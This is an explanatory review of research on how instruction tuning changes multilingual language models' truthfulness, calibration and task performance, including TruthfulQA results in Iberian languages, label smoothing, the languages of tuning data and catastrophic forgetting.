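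Calvo Figueras and colleagues trained another judge to detect uninformative answers from base models. On average, 94.0% of the base models' answers were informative in English and 93.5% in Basque, but only 81.3% in Spanish, 85.1% in Catalan and 81.6% in Galician. About 75% of Llama 3 70B's answers were informative in each of the three Romance languages. The examples had the same content in every language, so something else must have led the models to give the uninformative reply more often in some languages than in others. Calvo Figueras and colleagues don't explain the difference.

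Subtracting the uninformative answers from the truthful ones gives a rough estimate of the share that were both truthful and informative, assuming every uninformative answer counted as truthful. This lowers the base models' average from 51.7% to 33.0% in Spanish, from 50.0% to 35.1% in Catalan, and from 54.1% to 35.7% in Galician. The average falls less in English, from 46.3% to 40.3%, and in Basque, from 42.1% to 35.6%. English becomes the base models' best language, and the other four end up within three points of each other.

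This correction affects how much tuning seems to help. Tuning appears to raise Llama 3.1 70B's Spanish score by less than 4 points, from 62.5% to 66.2%. But 22.5% of the base model's Spanish answers were uninformative, and these account for at least part of its score. The gain in answers that are both true and useful must be much larger, unless the tuned model also declines to answer often. The team could not measure this automatically because its informativeness judges did not work well on tuned models.

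The base models seldom declined to answer in Basque, so there is little to correct. They repeated the misconceptions instead. When asked in Basque what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, all the models said that you get two earthworms.

### Human marks for Llama 3 70B

People graded both versions of only one model, Llama 3 70B, on the same 100 questions in each language. The last column of the table below, calculated from the other two, gives the minimum number of answers that were both truthful and informative. This minimum is the exact number if every uninformative answer counted as truthful. Each cell shows the base model's figure, then the tuned model's.

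| Language | Truthful | Informative | Both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36 → 67 | 98 → 97 | 34 → 64 |
| Spanish | 58 → 70 | 67 → 93 | 25 → 63 |
| Catalan | 58 → 62 | 72 → 97 | 30 → 59 |
| Galician | 60 → 58 | 71 → 96 | 31 → 54 |
| Basque | 54 → 48 | 91 → 91 | 45 → 39 |

When non-answers earn no credit, tuning helped this model about as much in Spanish and Catalan as in English. The gain is about 38 points in Spanish, 29 in Catalan and 23 in Galician, compared with 30 in English. On the usual truthfulness score, which credits non-answers, tuning seems to help a lot in English, somewhat in Spanish and not at all in Galician, but the gains there look small mostly because of that marking rule.

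Basque is the exception. The base model was truthful on 54 answers and the tuned model on 48, and both were informative on 91, so declining to answer can't explain the difference. It could still easily be chance. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points, which is more than the gap itself. For English, the gap of 31 points is more than four times its standard error.

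Because both versions answered the same questions, a better test looks only at the questions on which one was truthful and the other was not. The published totals don't include the number of such questions. If there were 40, the base model must have been the truthful one on 23 and the tuned model on 17, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 43% of the time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if there were barely more than six such questions, the fewest possible. If there were exactly six, with the base model truthful on all of them, the probability would be about 3%.

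The judges, which marked all 817 questions, don't show a loss in Basque either. One gave the tuned model 3.5 points more than the base model, and the other rated them equal. The evidence supports the claim that tuning improved Llama 3 70B by about 30 points in English without a clear matching gain in Basque, but not that it made the model less truthful in Basque.

The judge may overrate tuned models in Basque, where it scored all three 4 to 13 points higher than people did but scored the base Llama 6 points lower. People marked only 100 of the questions, so some difference is expected, but a bias like this would exaggerate the benefit of tuning. It might have inflated the 10-point gain of Llama 3 8B, whose tuned version was truthful 47% of the time according to the judge but on only 34 of the 100 answers that people marked. The bias is too small to account for Gemma's 30-point gain.

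Tuned models also had more chances to make mistakes because they wrote longer answers. Markers had to check any claims and statistics that went beyond the reference answers. When asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster, the tuned Gemma 2 27B gave a correct one-sentence answer in Spanish, Catalan and Galician. In Basque it also chose the hare, but wrongly added that tortoises average 10 to 15 kilometres an hour.

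### American questions in Basque

TruthfulQA was written in English, and many of its questions are about the United States. One asks what it is illegal to do to a flag there. The correct answer is nothing, although many people think burning one is a crime. The translators kept the American setting because replacing such questions with local ones would have given each language a different test. They also translated proverbs word for word, including the one about an apple a day. They changed a question about what "coma" originally stood for to ask what it stood for in English, since the supposed acronym makes no sense in other languages.

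A wrong answer to the flag question in Basque could therefore mean that the model repeats a myth, that it doesn't know American law, or that it knows the law only in English. Laws can also change, making a true answer false.

VeritasQA, which Aula-Blasco and colleagues released in 2025, avoids these problems by using only questions whose answers do not depend on place or time. It has 288 questions from TruthfulQA and 65 new ones, in English, Spanish, Catalan and Galician. It leaves out the other 529 TruthfulQA questions, nearly two thirds of that test, so a gap between English and Galician scores is less likely to come from unfamiliarity with the United States.

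Calvo Figueras and colleagues compared the tuned models' scores on the 288 universal questions with their scores on the other 529, though they did not run VeritasQA itself. All the models did much better on the universal questions in every language, and some came close to 90%. They conclude that a test without questions about particular places and times will soon be too easy, and that people do ask models about these things. Both points are fair, but they justify including questions about the Basque Country at least as much as questions about American flags. Neither test includes misconceptions that are common only among Basque speakers.

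The comparison covered only tuned models, so it doesn't show whether tuning helps more on universal questions. Comparing base and tuned models on each group of questions would be simple, and it might explain some of Llama's small gain in Basque. For example, tuning might have taught the model to reject myths about earthworms but not about American law.

Translation quality seems to matter little. The team also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate the test, and the tuned models' average scores on that version were within about a point of those on the professional translation in all four languages. In Basque, the average was 56.1% with the machine translation and 55.1% with the professional one. About 100 of the 817 answers were marked differently, often because a synonym changed the model's reply, but the changes cancelled out. This makes the average scores from EU21's machine-translated tests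 more credible. It is weaker evidence about single questions, or about languages that machines translate badly.

### Measuring confidence

A false answer does less harm if the model signals that it may be wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are correct.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts N answers into M groups, or bins, by confidence and computes

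ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is the average confidence. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 50% confidence and gets 30 right, then answers 40 with 90% confidence and gets 24 right. The first group has no error. The second was right only 60% of the time, 30 points less than its confidence. The total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 30 = 12 points.

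Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, measured how well models' confidence matched their accuracy before and after tuning. Rather than compare released pairs of base and tuned models, they applied supervised fine-tuning to three base models, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each was tuned on one of three public instruction datasets (Alpaca, OpenHermes or the Tülu 3 mixture), all in widely used languages. The main test was GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU with about 14,000 questions in each of 42 languages. The researchers used likelihood scoring, rescaled the probabilities of the four options to add up to 100%, and took the highest as the model's confidence in its answer.

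The table shows averages over the 42 languages. Each cell gives the values for the base model, the tuned model, and a model tuned with label smoothing, a remedy explained below.

| Model | Tuning data | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Alpaca | 32.6 / 37.0 / 36.8 | 5.1 / 24.2 / 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 32.6 / 37.2 / 37.0 | 5.1 / 31.7 / 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tülu 3 | 32.6 / 35.9 / 36.0 | 5.1 / 18.5 / 4.3 |
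| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 35.4 / 34.8 / 35.5 | 4.1 / 19.2 / 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 35.4 / 37.2 / 37.4 | 4.1 / 5.3 / 4.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Tülu 3 | 35.4 / 39.1 / 39.4 | 4.1 / 6.6 / 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 43.1 / 44.0 / 44.1 | 2.3 / 16.2 / 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 43.1 / 43.9 / 43.8 | 2.3 / 7.1 / 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 | 43.1 / 44.0 / 44.1 | 2.3 / 7.3 / 3.8 |

Calibration got worse in all nine cases, but by very different amounts. Tuning on OpenHermes barely changed Mistral's calibration but made Gemma's much worse. If almost all of Gemma's calibration error was overconfidence, the tuned model's average confidence was about 69%, while its accuracy was 37%.

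Llama's accuracy rose by about a point and the Gemma models' by between three and five. Huang and colleagues describe the gains as marginal or absent, which fits Llama but not Gemma. The Gemma models' confidence still grew far more than their accuracy.

### Overconfidence in different languages

The results by language don't support the idea that tuning on English does the most harm in the languages furthest from it. The next table shows the effect of OpenHermes on two of the models, again with the calibration error for the base, tuned and smoothed versions.

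| Language | Gemma 2 2B, accuracy (%) | Gemma 2 2B, error (points) | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.1 → 52.9 | 3.2 / 31.1 / 4.5 | 60.3 → 62.7 | 2.0 / 7.4 / 1.4 |
| Spanish | 38.1 → 45.8 | 4.2 / 32.3 / 6.2 | 52.5 → 54.8 | 2.3 / 7.9 / 1.9 |
| Arabic | 32.9 → 37.6 | 5.5 / 35.4 / 4.7 | 45.3 → 45.9 | 2.5 / 8.4 / 2.7 |
| Ukrainian | 33.1 → 38.8 | 5.1 / 39.5 / 4.2 | 46.0 → 47.0 | 2.2 / 12.7 / 4.2 |
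| Bengali | 30.1 → 33.2 | 6.9 / 37.3 / 4.6 | 37.5 → 37.9 | 2.7 / 8.6 / 2.9 |
| Yoruba | 27.6 → 29.6 | 6.8 / 24.0 / 6.5 | 30.8 → 31.0 | 5.2 / 5.4 / 6.5 |

For both models, the damage is greater in Ukrainian than in English and smallest in Yoruba. The most vulnerable languages here seem to be those the model handles moderately well, enough to answer confidently but not enough to answer correctly.

Huang and colleagues report worse calibration after instruction tuning in all languages. They illustrate this with English, French, Japanese, Swahili and Chinese, but their Yoruba results don't always show it. Llama's calibration error in Yoruba hardly changes after tuning on OpenHermes or the Tülu 3 mixture. Mistral's falls slightly with both, and its accuracy also rises from 26.5% to 31.3% with the Tülu 3 mixture.

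A low calibration error in Yoruba is of little value, however, if the model doesn't know the answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25%, and is right a quarter of the time, is perfectly calibrated but useless. The base Mistral comes close to this in Yoruba. The entropy of its probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, is 1.945 bits, and the maximum for four options is 2.

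The researchers also tested the models on MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question in 29 languages, but the reported averages do not match the tables for single languages. One smoothed Llama model averages 35.0% across all the languages, yet scores 28.2% in English and 23.5% in Spanish. By the averages, Mistral's calibration appeared to improve after tuning on OpenHermes, but the separate tables show it getting worse in English, Spanish and German. Those tables do include some exceptions where tuning improved calibration. With the Tülu 3 mixture, Llama's calibration error fell from 21.9 to 10.8 points in Spanish and from 25.1 to 7.5 in Arabic. The base Llama was badly calibrated on this test, which left room for improvement.

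### Label smoothing

In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for the correct token approaches 100%. The model never gets credit for leaving some room for doubt. Label smoothing changes the target. With K possible tokens and a smoothing rate β, the loss for one prediction is

−Σₖ [(1 − β)δₖ + β/K] log P(k),

where δₖ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If there were only four possible tokens and β were 0.1, the model would do best by giving the correct one a probability of 92.5% and each of the others 2.5%. Going higher would increase the loss.

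A smoothing rate of 0.1 reduced the average error in all nine cases on GlobalMMLU, with almost no effect on accuracy. After OpenHermes or the Tülu 3 mixture, it brought the error to within about 1.5 points of the base model's, and for Gemma slightly below it. The smoothing applied only to the instruction data, so developers would not need text in Bengali or Ukrainian to benefit in those languages.

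With Alpaca, smoothing left most of the damage in place, and in Yoruba it made Llama's error a little worse. Doubling the smoothing rate from 0.1 to 0.2 could also lower accuracy. Mistral, tuned on Alpaca, fell from 55.1% to 46.9% in English.

Huang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning makes a network's internal representations less varied, and that less variety is associated with worse calibration. They didn't test whether this happened in their models. They also didn't include preference tuning, so released models may behave differently.

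### Confidence in words

Chatbot users don't see the model's probabilities, so they judge its confidence from its wording. Huang and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know how far to trust the confidence a model states in words.

Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that the tuned Gemma 2 27B, the most truthful model in their study, could answer the same question differently depending on the language. They asked it who wrote a line about not finding peace by avoiding life. In English, it replied that people often attribute the line to Virginia Woolf but that there is no definitive proof. In Spanish and Galician, it named Woolf without that caveat. In Basque, it credited the psychologist Abraham Maslow and explained how the line fits his pyramid of human needs. This was the least accurate answer, and it expressed no doubt. The researchers found more generally that the model's English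 answers were longer and better explained than its answers in the other languages.

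## Does it matter which languages the instruction data is in?

The languages in the instruction data strongly affect how well a small model answers non-English requests, but matter less for multiple-choice questions. A few dozen or a few hundred examples in other languages often give most of the benefit, although a small model may need thousands to get the full gain in arithmetic. Large multilingual models do nearly as well with English data alone.

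Released models such as BayLing and Vicuna differ in too many ways to settle this question, so better evidence comes from controlled experiments on a single base model. Nearly all of these experiments compare tuned models with one another and don't report a score for the base model, so they can show which data works better but not whether tuning raised or lowered the model's ability.

### Forty examples among thousands

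Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They used Google Translate to translate 4,640 English requests and their answers into 11 other languages. To score a model in Finnish, for example, they compared its answers with those of a model tuned on the full Finnish set. A larger PaLM 2 model judged each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. A win counted as 1, a split decision as a half and a loss as 0, so a score of 50% means the two models did equally well.

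Tuning in any one language carried over to the others. Even the model tuned in Hindi, the weakest on average, scored over 30% in nine of the 11 other languages. Replacing 40 of the English examples with examples in the 11 other languages, fewer than four per language, substantially improved the scores in those languages. Repeating the experiment with only five other languages also raised scores in six languages that were not in the data.

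It isn't clear what the 40 examples taught the model. Four examples are too few to teach it Estonian, and replying in the wrong language wasn't its main fault, since models tuned on a single language already used the right one in 239 of the 240 answers the team checked. Related languages didn't help each other more. Among seven Slavic languages, Slovak data helped least with Czech, although speakers of the two can largely understand each other.

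Shaham and colleagues also compared their tuned models with the untuned PaLM 2-S and found large improvements in every language. Such comparisons are rare, but this one covers only instruction following, where an untuned model is bound to do worse.

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, studied models pretrained mostly on English, chiefly Llama 2 7B. They started with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French. GPT-3.5 then rated the helpfulness of each model's answers from 1 to 6. Ratings for non-English answers rose sharply with the first added language and levelled off with three languages in the data. This was true even for languages the data didn't include. Answers in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic remained mostly nonsense, because pretraining had included so little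 of them.

Any answer in the wrong language got the lowest rating, so much of the gain could come from the model learning to reply in the user's language. The other tests support this explanation. Extra tuning languages brought no consistent gain on X-CSQA, a commonsense test where the model answers with a letter from A to E. Accuracy was flat on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kew and colleagues scored XNLI by likelihood to compare the tuned models directly with the base model, and concluded that instruction tuning brought no measurable gain there. Gains were small on a reading test where the answer is a phrase from a passage.

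Two studies cited by Kew and colleagues also found that multilingual tuning improved open-ended chat answers. Chen and others, in a paper first released in 2023, compared monolingual and multilingual versions of the Alpaca instructions. Weber and others (2024) extended the question to models pretrained in several languages. We can't infer from either finding how multilingual tuning affects factual recall or arithmetic.

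Experiments that replace English examples with examples in other languages are also hard to interpret, as *English is Not All You Need* (2026) points out. If English performance falls, the model may lack the capacity for more languages, or it may just have been trained on less English data. That study instead keeps the amount of data per language fixed as it adds languages.

### Fluent answers with more factual errors

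In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) tuned Llama 2 13B on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 English instructions, and tested it in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. They also tried adding machine translations of the data into the other three languages, tuning on only 1,000 English instructions, and starting from Tower 7B, a version of Llama 2 7B further pretrained in ten languages. They scored several qualities of each answer separately.

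In each language, native or fluent speakers scored the answers to 30 requests on a scale from 0 to 2. Each cell below gives the English score, then the average for the three other languages.

| Base model | Tuning data | Factual accuracy | Helpfulness | Fluency | Right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 15,000 English | 1.80 / 1.46 | 1.77 / 1.35 | 2.00 / 1.81 | 2.00 / 1.87 |
| Llama 2 13B | The same, plus translations | 1.79 / 1.24 | 1.79 / 1.09 | 2.00 / 1.82 | 1.93 / 1.96 |
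| Llama 2 13B | 1,000 English | 1.83 / 1.16 | 1.60 / 0.94 | 1.97 / 1.25 | 2.00 / 1.27 |
| Tower 7B | 15,000 English | 1.87 / 1.31 | 1.80 / 1.24 | 2.00 / 1.94 | 2.00 / 1.89 |
| Tower 7B | The same, plus translations | 1.82 / 1.26 | 1.57 / 1.20 | 2.00 / 1.78 | 1.87 / 1.92 |

Llama 2 13B tuned on 15,000 English instructions usually wrote fluent answers in the right language, but its non-English answers contained more factual errors than its English ones. For example, it explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often made them up in the other languages.

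The study doesn't establish that English-only tuning caused the drop from 1.80 to 1.46, because all seven of its set-ups use tuned models and there is no untuned baseline to compare them with. Only about 2% of Llama 2's pretraining data is in languages other than English, so the base model may well have been weaker in French before any tuning. Different people also marked each language. The French answers scored 1.33 for accuracy and the Russian ones 1.63, but the Russian answers scored lower for fluency. GPT-3.5, which marked a larger set of answers, also rated the English ones more accurate, at 1.82 compared with 1.61.

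Adding translated instructions didn't improve factual accuracy. With them, Llama 2 scored lower outside English on both accuracy, at 1.24, and helpfulness. The sample was only thirty requests per language, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell less, from 1.61 to 1.49, so the safest conclusion is that the translations didn't help.

These results seem to conflict with Kew and colleagues' finding that a second tuning language is necessary. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. With only 1,000 English instructions, Llama 2 13B often answered in English or mixed languages, and a smaller sample of Dolly gave similar results. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also matters. In full fine-tuning, a rate of 10⁻⁵ worked well, while 10⁻⁴ made models switch to English and 10⁻⁶ left some answers irrelevant to the request. A comparison of English and multilingual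 data at a single learning rate may therefore partly reflect how well that rate suits each dataset.

### How much data each task needs

Few experiments measure both reasoning and instruction following. Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues measured both in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025), using two sizes of Cohere's multilingual Aya 23 model and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept 10,000 English examples of each task and added 0 to 5,000 examples in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. They also tested Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which were not in the tuning data.

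The tasks were answering open requests, summarising news and solving arithmetic problems. GPT-4o rated the answers to open requests from 1 to 5, and ROUGE-L scored the summaries by their word overlap with a reference. For arithmetic, the models were trained on mCoT's training data and tested on MGSM with eight examples in the prompt. The table gives averages over the seven languages other than English, calculated from the published scores.

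| Task | Model | English data only | 100 examples per added language | 400 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open requests (1–5) | Aya 7B | 3.56 | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3.76 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.30 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.79 |
| | Aya 35B | 4.22 | 4.28 | 4.28 | 4.27 |
| Summaries (ROUGE-L × 100) | Aya 7B | 24 | 26 | 26 | 27 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| | Aya 35B | 28 | 28 | 28 | 29 |
| Arithmetic (% correct) | Aya 7B | 22 | 29 | 34 | 38 |
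| | Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| | Aya 35B | 60 | 62 | 64 | 61 |

The small Aya model got most of its gain on open-ended requests and summaries from 400 examples per language, but it kept improving in arithmetic up to 5,000. The large Aya model gained little on any task, because English data alone had already brought it to 60% in arithmetic.

After tuning on English arithmetic problems alone, Llama solved 58% of problems in English but only 19% in Spanish and 20% in Portuguese. With 100 examples in each added language, it reached 50% in Spanish and 54% in Portuguese, although none of the data was in Portuguese. So few examples can't have taught it the arithmetic or the languages, which means it must have had most of the ability already.

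Even English-only tuning may have lowered Llama's score in Spanish. In *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data*, the base version of the older Llama 3 8B solved 47.2% of the Spanish problems, compared with 19% after English-only tuning here. The two studies used different prompts and marking, so this is only weak evidence. If there was a loss, a little multilingual data reversed it, which suggests that tuning had worsened how the model answered rather than its knowledge of mathematics.

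Scores in languages left out of the data generally rose and fell with scores in the included languages, but the gap between them hardly narrowed. In Arabic, for instance, the small Aya model's arithmetic score rose from 1% to only 17%. The choice of added languages also mattered for open-ended requests. This model's Arabic ratings rose from 3.33 to 3.62 when the team added Japanese and Chinese data, and fell from 3.45 to 3.24 when they added Spanish and French.

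Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that data in languages with the Latin alphabet works better for arithmetic. But the scores were 37.4% against 36.6%, a difference much too small to support the claim, since three runs of the small Aya model on English data alone scored 50%, 44% and 47% on the same English problems.

Most developers train on many tasks at once, so the team also trained models on all three tasks together. The small Aya model's best arithmetic average, now including English, fell from 41% to 34%, while the large model's best rose from 66% to 69%. The researchers attribute the small model's decline to interference between tasks. It may also be due to having only 5,000 English arithmetic examples instead of 10,000, though the large model improved despite the same reduction.

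Some individual scores in these combined runs are hard to believe. The small model's Portuguese arithmetic score went from 34% to 3% to 48% over three runs, each with slightly more data than the last. The large model, tuned only on English, solved 63% of the problems in French but 27% in Spanish, although it had scored 68% in Spanish when it trained on arithmetic alone. Incorrectly formatted answers could easily cause swings like these. The broad pattern across sizes is still convincing because it appears in all three tasks.

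### Native and translated instructions

Translation is the cheapest way to produce instruction data in a new language, but the translated data keeps the topics of the original, so an English request about filing an American tax return is still about American taxes in Chinese. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, tested whether this matters. They tuned eight base models on instructions that volunteers had written in Spanish, Russian or Chinese. For comparison, they tuned the same models on equal amounts of volunteer-written English data, translated into the same language by Google Translate or Cohere's language model Command R.

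TyDi QA (a Russian reading test) and CMMLU (a Chinese exam on subjects that include Chinese culture) were written in the language being tested. XQuAD (another reading test), MGSM and the multilingual MMLU are translations from English, and their scores are averages over the three languages. Each cell below gives the percentage score with native data, then Command R's translations, then Google's.

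| Base model | TyDi QA | CMMLU | XQuAD, exact match | MGSM | Translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.3 / 28.8 / 25.5 | 32.7 / 30.2 / 31.2 | 30.3 / 20.8 / 21.1 | 9.3 / 9.1 / 8.1 | 35.6 / 33.4 / 33.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 33.6 / 34.4 / 30.7 | 48.7 / 48.3 / 46.4 | 17.4 / 14.8 / 14.5 | 32.5 / 33.6 / 36.8 | 52.5 / 54.4 / 53.1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 37.0 / 34.2 / 27.2 | 72.3 / 68.4 / 67.6 | 34.9 / 24.9 / 22.0 | 40.9 / 38.1 / 40.8 | 50.2 / 49.6 / 49.8 |
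| Qwen1.5 14B | 34.4 / 33.0 / 32.1 | 78.2 / 76.2 / 75.8 | 36.5 / 28.5 / 26.4 | 52.8 / 49.1 / 52.1 | 58.3 / 56.3 / 56.1 |

Qwen1.5 7B scores almost 10 points lower on TyDi QA and almost 5 points lower on CMMLU when it is tuned on Google's translations instead of native data, but it does about as well with either on MGSM and MMLU. The likely reason is that MGSM and the translated MMLU keep the English-speaking topics of the original tests. If tuning on translated data weakens a model's knowledge of Chinese subjects, questions about American law won't detect the loss.

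However, this explanation is incomplete, because XQuAD is a translation and shows the widest gap of all. The translated MMLU also shows a gap when the comparison is limited to Chinese. Across the five largest models, native data leads the average of the two translations by 2.6 points on the Chinese MMLU, compared with 3.1 on CMMLU. Native and translated data appear equal on MMLU partly because the results average Chinese with Spanish and Russian, where native data gave less of an advantage.

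To separate the effect of topics from that of translation errors, Chen and colleagues translated the native Chinese data into English and back. The resulting data kept its Chinese topics but had two rounds of translation errors. Every model still scored higher on CMMLU with this data than with data translated from English, which suggests that topics matter more than translation errors. The size of the gain depended on the translator. For Qwen1.5 7B, it was 2.9 points with Google's translations and only 0.5 with Command R's. The Russian results were mixed, perhaps because there were only 423 Russian examples.

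The paper doesn't report scores for untuned models, but one of its experiments gives an approximate baseline. At a hundredth of the usual learning rate, Qwen1.5 7B scored about 72% on CMMLU with any of the three datasets, so the tuning had probably changed it very little. At the usual rate, it scored 72.3% with native data and about 68% with translations, so the translated data seems to have caused a loss, while the native data brought no real gain. On TyDi QA, Llama 2 and Gemma scored 4 to 5 points lower at the usual rate than at the low rate, even with native data. When the translated data covered eight languages instead of one, Qwen's CMMLU score rose to 71.4%, but native data still led by more than 10 points on XQuAD.

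Results on open-ended answers are the least consistent. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo strongly preferred models tuned on native data when the questions were translated from English, but not when users had written them in the target language. This is the opposite of what the topic explanation predicts. A second judge, Command R+, showed little preference on either set. Kew and colleagues also found no significant difference in chat between models tuned on native and translated data. Judges' ratings of helpfulness are therefore a poor way to test whether translated data harms knowledge.

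### Results from 2026

*Multi-SFT* (2026), the most direct recent comparison, tuned each of nine models twice, once on a multilingual dataset and once on the same source data left in English. The multilingual version did better on multilingual tests for seven of the nine models, and the English version did better on English tests for seven of the nine, usually by a modest margin. All three sizes of EuroLLM, when tuned on the multilingual data, also scored above their official tuned releases on the multilingual average, by 0.6, 1.9 and 2.2 points. That average combines exam questions with translation and other tasks, so it doesn't isolate knowledge.

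Chain-of-thought data is now a large part of tuning, and most of it is in English. According to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), NVIDIA translated the prompts and final answers in its Nemotron data into five languages but left the reasoning in English. In *Is continuous CoT better suited for multi-lingual reasoning?* (2026), models trained only on English reasoning scored much lower in other languages than in English, although a base model might show a similar gap. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) tuned Qwen3 8B on medical reasoning in one language or in three. The three-language version matched or beat the single-language versions, which did worse in the two languages they weren't tuned on.

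With reinforcement learning, however, models can do better by reasoning in English even when the questions are in another language. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compared models rewarded for reasoning in English with models rewarded for reasoning in the language of the question. The models rewarded for English were more accurate, by 2.8 points in languages that the training covered and by 4.0 points in others. These figures include only pairs in which the reward successfully controlled the language of the reasoning.

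A shared task at WMT 2026, the annual machine translation conference, tested instruction following in 24 languages. Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST*, describe one entry. They tuned Qwen3 8B on about 1.2 million examples, most of them adapted from Alpaca with care to avoid tasks that translation breaks, such as finding a rhyme. Half of these asked for an answer in a different language from that of the instruction or the accompanying text. They call the starting model the base, but it is the ordinary Qwen3 release, which already follows instructions, so the results show the effect of more tuning rather than of instruction tuning as a whole.

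Google's Gemma 4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the average before and after the extra tuning.

| Task | Ten target languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 3.60 → 3.88 | 2.93 → 2.83 |
| Summaries | 3.32 → 3.51 | 2.66 → 2.23 |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 4.18 → 3.35 | 3.64 → 3.04 |

The extra data improved answers to open-ended questions in nine of the ten target languages, most of all in Czech and Slovak, while English declined slightly. But answers to questions about a passage got much worse in every language, and the languages outside the target group did worse on all three tasks. Questions about a passage make up about two thirds of the test, so the overall average fell from 3.61 to 3.13.

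Sant and colleagues suggest that the shared task's own training data, at 7% of the mixture, was too small a share to preserve the skill of answering from a passage. This is a guess, because they didn't test the datasets separately. Their results do show that more instruction data in a language can improve a model's chat answers in that language while weakening its reading comprehension.

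## Why would instruction tuning lower scores in other languages?

Instruction tuning seems to lower scores mostly by changing which answers a model gives, and less by erasing what it learned in pretraining. The best-documented cause is that models tuned only on English data tend to answer in English, even when the question is in another language. This doesn't explain the lower scores on questions about local facts, whose cause is still uncertain.

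The five main proposals predict different patterns of loss, and more than one could apply to the same model.

| Proposed cause | Where scores should fall most | Tested outside English? |
|---|---|---|
| Training overwrites weights that other languages use | Languages missing from the tuning data, especially after long training | Yes, mostly in small or old models |
| The model misreads what a prompt calls for | Prompts that resemble the tuning data, so mostly English ones | No |
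| The model comes to prefer English answers | Written answers in other languages | Yes |
| Training on unfamiliar facts teaches the model to guess | Factual questions, after long training | No |
| The tuning data is too narrow | Subjects and formats that the data leaves out | Partly |

### Overwritten weights

The simplest explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erodes what a model learned earlier. A multilingual model uses many of the same weights for all its languages, and each training step adjusts those weights to better predict the current examples. If the examples are all in English, the adjustments don't account for their effect on Swahili, and over thousands of steps they can make the model worse at it. Scores should therefore fall most in languages that are missing from the tuning data and unlike the languages in it, and they should keep falling as training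 continues.

An early sign of this came from mBERT, a small, older multilingual model. *Don't Use English Dev* (2020) reports that when mBERT was trained to classify documents using only English examples, Spanish accuracy rose along with English accuracy, but Japanese accuracy fell. Turkish accuracy also slipped on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained an 8-layer model on passages in English or French, then continued with English text only. The model almost stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal processing of French lasted longer. To measure this, the team compared the model's internal states for normal French sentences with its states for the same tokens in random order, which should differ greatly if the model can still process French.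 They did until about step 100, then quickly became alike. If the team returned French to the training data before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but after that point it relearned French much less easily. The team found similar results with English and Turkish, which share far less grammar than English and French do.

The model quickly stops writing French because every English example pushes the weights in much the same direction. With a learning rate of η, steady pushes move a weight by about ηt in t steps, so moving it a distance d takes about d/η steps. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower decay of the internal states to random variation between batches of examples. Random pushes partly cancel out, so they move a weight by only about η√t, and moving it the same distance takes about (d/η)² steps. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore triple the time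 before a behaviour disappears, but multiply the time before its internal basis disappears by nine. The team's experiments with an artificial grammar fitted this pattern.

These were tiny models trained on plain text, so the figure of 100 steps doesn't apply to released models. But the results suggest that a short round of tuning suppresses a language without erasing it. A developer's full tuning process, with millions of examples, might still erase it.

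*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, offers some evidence against simple forgetting. It compares versions of one English-centred base model after training on different data mixtures. The table shows some of the scores in percent.

| Added training data | English MMLU | Spanish MMLU | English MGSM | Spanish MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.8 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 50.4 |
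| Basque instructions | 63.7 | 57.8 | 67.6 | 58.4 |
| Basque and English instructions | 61.3 | 58.9 | 78.0 | 67.6 |
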